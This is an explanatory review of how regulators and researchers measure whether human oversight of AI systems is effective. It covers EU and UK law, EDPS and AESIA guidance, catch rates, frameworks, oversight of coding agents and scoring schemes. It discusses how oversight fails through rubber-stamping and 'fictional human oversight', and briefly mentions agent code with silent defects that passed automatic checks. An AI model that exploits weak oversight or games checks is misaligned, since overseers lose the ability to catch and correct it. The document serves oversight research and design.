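The duty on AI literacy, which already applies to all providers and deployers, has become weaker. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. An employer could probably comply by offering a suitable course, whatever its staff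 learned from it. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent to do so.

### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as consent. The rule does not cover decisions in which a person takes a real part, so organisations have an incentive to involve someone.

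Laux gives the example of a university that uses an AI system to recommend applicants. Article 22 does not apply if an employee makes the final decision. If even nominal involvement were enough, the university could avoid the rule by having an employee approve the recommendations without reviewing them. Article 14 of the AI Act does not have this gap because it covers high-risk systems whether they make decisions or only recommend them.

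EU regulators' 2017 guidance, quoted by Laux, requires oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, this means reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data, and weigh up and interpret the recommendation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, also warned in 2019 that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019).

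Routine agreement proves little without the second part of that test. An audit described by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed 95% of the recommendations made by Viogén, a system that scores the risk of domestic violence. The officers could have caught every error if 5% of the recommendations were wrong, but at most half if 10% were. A regulator would need the error rate or evidence of what the officers examined to tell which was the case.

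The EDPS recommends that, as a precaution, organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and arrange effective oversight. This is advice on good practice, not an interpretation of the GDPR, but it removes the advantage of adding a person who only clicks to approve what the system recommends.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

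Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) gives 5 February 2026 as the date this definition took effect. The rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same definition.

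The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, described a solely automated process as one that excludes any human influence on the outcome. Read literally, this would mean that one careless click by a person was enough to stop a decision from counting as solely automated. The new definition clearly rules this out, although the ICO considers it a clarification of its existing position.

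The legal consequences of a decision being solely automated have changed too. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may make more decisions without a person, but they must tell people about significant ones and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved may therefore fail to offer these safeguards.

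Each decision has to be assessed separately for meaningful human involvement. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision qualifies. If the manager studies 40 of 1,000 applications and rejects the other 960 by clicking through them, those 960 rejections are solely automated, even though the manager had the same authority over all 1,000 applications. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

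The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from May, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO published its detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in draft on 31 March, and it will inform a statutory code of practice. The consultation on this draft closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026).

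### Advice from the EDPS and from Spain

Official guides go further than the laws in recommending that organisations measure oversight. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS recommends training overseers on real examples of the system's failures, giving them enough time, and having outsiders audit how people use the system as well as how the system performs. It also presents six principles from Laux for designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. One, transparency, includes publishing the results of tests of how well oversight works. The paper ends by calling for standardised metrics.

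The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns much of this into boxes to tick. It includes several measurements:

- performance indicators for oversight, such as the catch rate and the override rate
- how often operators agree and disagree with each other
- operators' average reaction time
- periodic tests of their decisions without the system
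- the accuracy and speed of their responses to planted anomalies.

Other boxes cover working conditions. Operators should have a maximum workload per shift, do no other tasks while overseeing the system, and get "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or distressing.

The checklist doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so an organisation could tick every box without being able to compute d′. It sets no targets for its measurements. Its one figure for auditing, a sample of 10% of the decision logs, is only an example. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a 10% sample of 10,000 logs would contain about ten errors, too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and warns that it is not a formal compliance test. It also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly, so a high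 override rate may be a reason to fix the system before deploying it.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act, developed with participants in a Spanish pilot of the Act. Its most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the guide's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in real use could harm someone. Airports avoid that danger by telling the screener at once that a threat was planted. People may also be more suspicious in a test environment than at work. The guide recommends evaluating people after training but gives no pass mark.

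For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It is wary of "human on the loop", which it defines as people being able to reverse an action only after the system has taken it. (Human Rights Watch used the same label for an operator who watches and can override a weapon.) Validating an action beforehand is safer if the person has time to think. But a radiologist who has to validate 30 flags an hour may catch fewer errors than one who validates 15, so AESIA's advice works only alongside something like the EDPS's workload limit. An organisation that followed both would need more overseers as the number of actions grew.

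### Documents, features and performance

An organisation can respond to these demands by producing a document, by changing the system or the job, or by showing how well its overseers perform.

| | Documents to hold | Features to provide | Performance to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Logs for at least six months | Override and stop controls, interpretable outputs, competent and supported staff, two checks of some biometric matches | Effective oversight, with no measure of it |
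| GDPR and UK rules | Evidence that reviewers assessed the case | Access to the input data, authority to change the decision in time | A real assessment of each significant decision |
| EDPS checklist | Roles, escalation rules, records of overrides, audits | Accessible override buttons, confidence scores, workload limits | Catch rate, override rate, reaction time, unaided performance, responses to planted anomalies |
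| AESIA guide | 32 documents, mainly requirements and manuals | Forced-error mode, off-switch, a log of both the proposed and the final action | Evaluation after training, responses to forced errors |

The binding rules are most specific about features, and almost all the measurements of performance come from voluntary guides. Even those guides can focus on paperwork. Of the 32 documents in the AESIA guide, 24 concern how the system meets other articles of the AI Act, such as those on data and cybersecurity, and how people can monitor this. One is a set of manuals describing the forced-error mode, but none is specifically a record of how people performed when it was used.

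A log of both the system's proposed action and the final action would be useful in any of these schemes. A hospital that records only the final decision cannot tell how often its radiologists overrode the tool, or how often they were right to do so.

### Checklists and experiments

Regulators will have to decide what counts as proof that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether someone has warned the overseer about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors can answer these questions quickly and cheaply. But a radiologist who confirms every flag without looking could pass all three checks, and so could the physicians who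 did worse with faulty suggestions despite their course in AI literacy.

In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and made the right corrections. Researchers could also compare several interfaces or working arrangements. This can reveal failures that a checklist would miss, since a checklist might record only that overseers have the authority to override the system. The EDPS describes an investigation by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and some from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

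The drawback of experiments is the money and expertise they require. Langer and colleagues point out that they need people who know how to design and interpret them, that one study is often not enough, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. An organisation may also have to repeat the test after an update or a change of staff. For some tasks, the cost could still be modest. A radiologist who spends two minutes on each of 200 prepared scans needs less than seven hours, or about $1,000 of her time at $150 an hour. A large hospital could afford to test all its radiologists this way, even after paying to prepare the scans, but a small firm with one reviewer and no researchers would find such a test much harder to run.

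Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That could miss the worst cases, because every item on the checklist can be ticked, giving a clear result, even if the overseer catches no errors. It would be safer to require a performance test wherever an uncaught error could do serious harm, and to use the checklist to find out why people fail the test.

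Some requirements would be difficult to test regardless of budget. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an experimenter has to choose one before counting errors. It is also unclear how to establish that someone "remains aware" of her tendency to over-rely on a system, since she could describe the tendency perfectly in an interview and still accept a wrong output an hour later. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

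### Unfinished standards and missing numbers

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Regulators presume that a system built to a harmonised European standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. Laux reports that in May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that included measures and procedures for human oversight. The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 was a committee draft, whose wording can still change, when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025. The Omnibus mentions the delay in preparing standards among the implementation problems that made the amendments necessary.

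Laux found that one earlier ISO report only emphasised the importance of people who are able to intervene, and another called for a "qualified human in the loop" to authorise automated decisions. Neither explained how to make the oversight effective.

The AI Act's oversight duties currently contain only two relevant numbers: how many people must verify certain biometric matches (two) and how long logs must be kept (six months). An auditor can check both without finding out whether anyone catches errors. Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's definition of a solely automated decision contain no numerical test of the reviewer. Pilots do have to complete a set number of landings, and reactor operators a set number of shifts, but these counts measure practice rather than skill.

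Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to record the burden that intervening places on the overseer or the organisation, and neither the EDPS checklist nor the AESIA guide includes it. The closest items in the checklist are reaction times, which measure part of the effort, and workload limits and accessible buttons, which should reduce it. The checklist also requires a way for operators to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, but it includes no such protection for rejecting a single output, which the Kaiser nurses said had lowered their scores. Yet the EDPS had argued in 2025 that operators must be able to override a system without fearing the consequences.

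The European Commission could fill this gap in the guidelines that the Omnibus requires it to issue on Article 26. It could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time to check an output and protection for people who make reasonable overrides. It could also advise deployers to record how long an override takes and what happens afterwards to the person who made it.

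## What do the frameworks cover, and what do they leave out?

If the Commission told deployers to record the burden an override places on the overseer, they would need a way to measure it. One of the broadest frameworks for human oversight, by Gaube and colleagues, includes that burden among the factors that determine whether a person can intervene. The framework came out of the 2025 research seminar on human oversight, and one of its worked examples is a tool used to check head CT scans for bleeding.

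### Two layers, three levels and a cycle

The framework separates the task from its oversight. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who use it, and the organisation's rules. The matching parts of the oversight layer are the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the overseers, and the organisation around them. User and overseer are roles, so one person can be both. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of an AI tool is a user, and when she rejects one of the tool's flags she is also an overseer.

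Oversight happens on at least three levels, which in the head-scan example look like this:

| Level | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists | Single flags and scans | Override a flag, ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of errors | Retrain or redesign the tool, restrict or suspend it |
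| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, reports of harm | Order retraining, withdraw approval |

Overseers at every level go through the same cycle. They monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary, and watch what happens. They can also pass a problem to another level. A radiologist who rejects three of the tool's flags on calcium deposits in one week corrects three scans, but if she reports the pattern, the safety team can have the tool retrained.

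Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is to take over when the system fails, then comes catching its errors, and the most demanding is for person and system to do better together than either would alone. Five preconditions have to hold for monitoring and intervention to succeed:

- Information availability: signs of trouble reach the overseer in time.
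- Information detection: she notices them.
- Information interpretation: she judges correctly how likely and how serious the problem is.
- Oversight capability: she has the authority, skill, willingness and awareness of the situation to act, and coordinates with other overseers.
- Intervention feasibility: a suitable intervention exists and is practical in the circumstances.

The three preconditions about information split what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access into three parts, which helps identify how to fix a failure. For example, a radiologist who never gets the images needs a different screen, one who overlooks a calcium deposit may need more time, and one who mistakes it for blood needs training.

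### The template and its trial

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form on which an organisation describes each layer and each step of the cycle. Small teams of co-authors filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head-scan diagnosis. They report that it clarified responsibilities in all four cases and revealed risks they might otherwise have missed. One such risk in hiring was that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, although the published hiring form doesn't mention this risk.

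In the trial, experts completed the form and found it helpful. But these experts had also helped write the paper, and they did not compare the form with any other method or test whether anyone oversaw a system better after using it.

The framework lists effort and "economic/reputational cost" under intervention feasibility. Effort covers mental load, time and physical resources. Neither the template nor any of the four completed forms includes a way to measure either. The template's entry on interventions covers only their types and timing. The head-scan form calls for oversight software that needs few extra clicks, and the air traffic form mentions workload studies as a way to discover that oversight has become infeasible, but neither specifies what to record.

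In the hiring form, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and the hiring manager's only way to intervene in real time is to ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. The form lists finishing quickly as one of her responsibilities and time-to-hire as an outcome. Every override therefore makes her look slower, but the form has no entry for how much slower. An organisation could easily add entries for the median time an override takes and any effect on the overseer's performance review.

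### What each kind of measure covers

The table compares this framework with the main measures of each kind. M means the measure produces a number or grade for that item, N means it only names the item or takes it as an input, and a dash means the item is absent. The row on meaningful human control includes the evaluation cascade, the driver ratings that George and colleagues collected, and a newer score from *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026). That score rates from 0 to 1 how far a state understands an autonomous cyber weapon, can predict and override it, has time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards.

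| | Authority | Information | Time | Influence on the outcome | Errors caught | Competence | Retention of competence | Cost to the person | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of authority | M | N | N | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Human share of the outcome | N | N | – | M | – | N | – | – | N |
| Catch rate, false-alarm rate and d′ | – | – | – | M | M | N | – | – | – |
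| Ratings of meaningful human control | M | M | M | N | N | M | – | N | – |
| Tests of competence | – | – | – | N | M | M | M | – | N |
| Studies of the burden of intervening | N | – | N | N | – | N | – | M | – |
| Models of review cost | N | – | N | N | N | N | – | – | M |
| EDPS checklist | N | N | N | M | M | M | M | N | – |
| Framework of Gaube and colleagues | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N |

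The broadest framework names every item in the table but doesn't measure any of them. No framework measures more than four items, and none measures both errors caught and the burden on the person. A hospital using only one framework could learn that its radiologists let errors through, but not whether they fail to see the errors or find them too burdensome to correct.

Several marks are open to dispute:

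- Levels of authority get an N for information because some levels of the ten-level scale depend on whether the computer reports what it did. One could call that a measurement, but the grade would stay the same if a hospital hid the scans from its radiologists.
- The catch rate and d′ get an N for competence because they also depend on the person's screen, workload and hours. Under standard conditions they would deserve an M.
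- Ratings of meaningful human control get an M for competence, although the cascade's score is one assessor's opinion. They get an N for influence because drivers rated how much control they felt they had.
- Tests of competence get an M for retention because Gan and Gan explain how to estimate it. Their own figures are only illustrative, though the colonoscopy studies did measure unaided performance more than once.
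- Studies of the burden of intervening get an M for cost to the person, but each captures a part of it, such as planning effort, boredom or legal risk. Nobody has added the parts up for a single override.
- Models of review cost get an M although they mostly calculate with assumed prices, hours or success rates. Chatrath and colleagues want a deployment to report its reliability, oversight burden and operating cost together, with the reviewers' success rate either measured or stated as an assumption.

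### Control by teams, managers and budgets

Most of these measures assess one person's judgment of one output. But other people choose the tool's settings, how many flags the radiologist gets and how long she has to review each one, and their decisions can matter more than hers.

Suppose the brain-scan tool misses 50 bleeds in 5,000 scans, and the radiologist sees only flagged scans. If a hospital committee decides that the tool should flag more scans, it might flag 30 of the 50 it missed. But the radiologist would also have more flags to review, many of them false, and the extra load might lower her catch rate from 80% to 70%. A report that covered only her performance would show oversight getting worse, even though the committee's decision may well have been right.

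Air traffic control has the same structure. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, controllers can override the software's advice within their own sector of airspace, while supervisors merge and split sectors to balance the load. A controller's chance of noticing bad advice depends partly on how many aircraft these changes leave in her sector.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, treat control as a capacity of the whole organisation. They call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently, for example because she lacks time, evidence or authority. Their proposed indicators include how long the organisation takes to detect and recover from an error, and what share of seriously wrong outputs somebody corrects before they have an effect. Both can be measured for a team without deciding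 who deserves the credit.

Control by the people at the top is harder to measure. A committee might restrict a tool twice a year, which is too seldom to calculate a catch rate. The hospital could instead hold a drill in which a simulated tool starts to misread scans from one machine, and time how long it takes somebody with the power to restrict the tool to do so. It should also ask who sets the throughput targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats an overseer as having authority only if overriding carries "no career cost under a throughput metric", and the overseer rarely chooses that metric.

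### Overseeing an agent before, during and after its work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also observes that the models of oversight it compares all assume that a person receives a classifier's output. People who work with AI agents do much of their oversight before the agent produces any output.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about the coding agents they used at work. They found four forms of oversight:

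- A priori control: developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete.
- Co-planning: they draft a plan with the agent and divide the work into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring: they watch the agent work and stop it if necessary.
- Post hoc review: they check and correct the result.

Developers discussed review the most and rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When developers did try to correct an agent midway, it often failed to recover, and one developer said the only remedy was to stop it, change the instructions and start again.

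A catch rate measures only how well someone reviews the agent's work. Suppose an agent working without guidance would make ten serious errors in a project. Developer F prevents five with her settings and three by correcting the plan, then catches one of the remaining two. Developer G prepares nothing and catches six of the ten. F's catch rate is 50% and G's is 60%, but F's project ends up with one error and G's with four. An employer could measure the effect of F's preparation by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without her settings and corrections, then comparing the number of errors. This is easier with an agent than with human staff, who would remember the task.

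Records of review can also look better than the review was. Developers used four shortcuts: they treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, relied on a quick skim to reveal problems, and trusted the agent on matters they did not know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A log would show a complete review by an experienced developer. Relying on tests is also risky because the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the automatic checks.

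The interviews cannot show how common these habits are, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company and all had chosen to use agents regularly. The study also provides little evidence about agents that work alone for hours, where monitoring may matter more. A survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even in those systems, one approval could cover ten steps, so an override rate per approval is not comparable with a rate per step.

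### How much oversight is enough?

None of these measures gives a target by itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. The paper proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI, several of which concern this gap. It also distinguishes the oversight achieved from the capacity for it, meaning the expertise, staff and tools available. A company with plenty of capacity can still have a large gap if it decides that using that capacity is too expensive.

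Automation can change both how much work needs checking and how well people can check it. Agents that write code faster than people produce more code to check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge needed to check it. But more capable agents may make fewer errors, and AI tools may help people find those that remain.

Chan and colleagues do not put the two quantities on a common scale, but for a single kind of error this is simple:

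catch rate needed = 1 − errors the organisation can tolerate / errors the system makes

Suppose the brain-scan tool raises 100 false flags a week and the hospital can tolerate 10 of them getting past its radiologists. The radiologists need to catch 90%, so if they catch 80%, the gap is 10 percentage points. If an update halves the number of false flags, they need to catch only 80%, and the gap closes without any change in their work. If the hospital instead keeps the old version, triples its scans, and still tolerates only 10, they need to catch about 97%.

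The 10 is the hard number to choose, because patients, radiologists and the finance department weigh delay, money and harm differently. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level. A company can use this method to see that its gap is growing, but not to judge whether the gap was acceptable to begin with.

The number of errors is also uncertain. One proposed metric is the share of AI-generated work found to have defects, broken down by how much review it had. Chan and colleagues take a rise in defects as a sign that the gap is growing, but they acknowledge that later checks may miss some errors, particularly if designed for human work. A fall in the number of errors found is just as ambiguous. If a hospital's radiologists used to find 80 false flags a week and now find 40, they may be catching 80% of 50 or 40% of 100. Second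 readings of a random sample would show which is the case.

A list of what agents may do without approval is easier to compile. It shows where a failure could do damage, but the need for oversight also depends on how reliable the agents are, and even when approval is required, it may be a formality.

### One score or a profile?

A hospital board comparing three tools would probably want a single score for each. These scores are usually weighted averages, which let a strength make up for a weakness even when it shouldn't.

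Nayak and colleagues weight understanding and prediction at 0.25 each in their score, the ability to override at 0.30, and time and auditing at 0.10 each. In one scenario, a weapon needs at least 0.875 to pass. They point out that a weapon with 0.60 for override and full marks for everything else passes with 0.88, although its override is well below the level assumed in setting the threshold. They therefore require a check of each component as well. The weighting for time causes an even worse result. A weapon whose actions become irreversible the moment anyone can see them gets 0 for time, but with full marks elsewhere it would pass with 0.90, even though nobody could stop an action after seeing it.

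Multiplying the components avoids this but hides other things. Suppose an assessor scores three radiologists' working arrangements on the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues:

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject button disconnected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Everything somewhat weak | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
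| Reject button rarely works | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

In the wording that Faas and colleagues quote, oversight is effective "if and only if" all four conditions hold, so the average of 0.75 for a disconnected button is wrong. The product is correct in that case, but it is the same for an arrangement that needs one repair and one that needs improvement everywhere. The product also falls as an assessor adds components. Four scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.66 and nine to 0.39, so a more thorough assessment would give the same arrangement a lower score.

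Some scores based on a product add a small constant so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that the result then depends on the constant. With four equally weighted conditions, its formula gives the disconnected button 0.32 if the constant is 0.01 and 0.10 if it is 0.0001. The paper recommends reporting combined scores only as a supplement to the separate ones, and setting minimum requirements that strengths elsewhere can't offset.

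A combined score also depends on whether its designer sees oversight as a benefit or a burden. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose an index for personal AI agents:

index = net value − λ × oversight burden

The burden includes the user's supervision time, the difficulty of her decisions and her accountability, and λ is its weight. Few measures account for this burden seriously. But for a given net value, more oversight always lowers the score. An agent that asks before every payment ranks below one that never asks, unless the errors its user prevents raise the net value enough to compensate. If those errors are rare and the evaluation is short, they may not affect the measured value.

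Adding measures makes more sense when they share a unit. A hospital can add the cost of review to the money it loses through missed errors. It can also multiply coverage by detection to get the share of errors caught. But even a total in money doesn't show who bears the burden. A new procedure that saves the hospital $50 a night but requires an hour of unpaid overtime from its radiologists could look like an improvement.

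With a profile, each item keeps its own indicator. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests several for people who review software:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Unaided catch rate on planted faults |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available |
| Information | Missing fields in the records of past decisions |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted faults over time, and override rate compared with the system's error rate |
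| Authority to halt | Time needed to stop the system in a drill |

A hospital could add measures of how long an override takes and what happens to people who make one. It would also need to read some of the individual cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining metrics with qualitative case reviews.

A profile gives an organisation more chances to advertise its best number and ignore the rest, so it should set a minimum for each essential item before anyone collects data. But each added minimum makes it more likely that a good arrangement will fail by mistake. If an arrangement is good enough on nine items, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, it will fail at least one test 37% of the time. A hospital can avoid most of these false failures by setting minimums only for essential items, such as a working reject button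 and an adequate catch rate, and by repeating any test that gives a borderline result.
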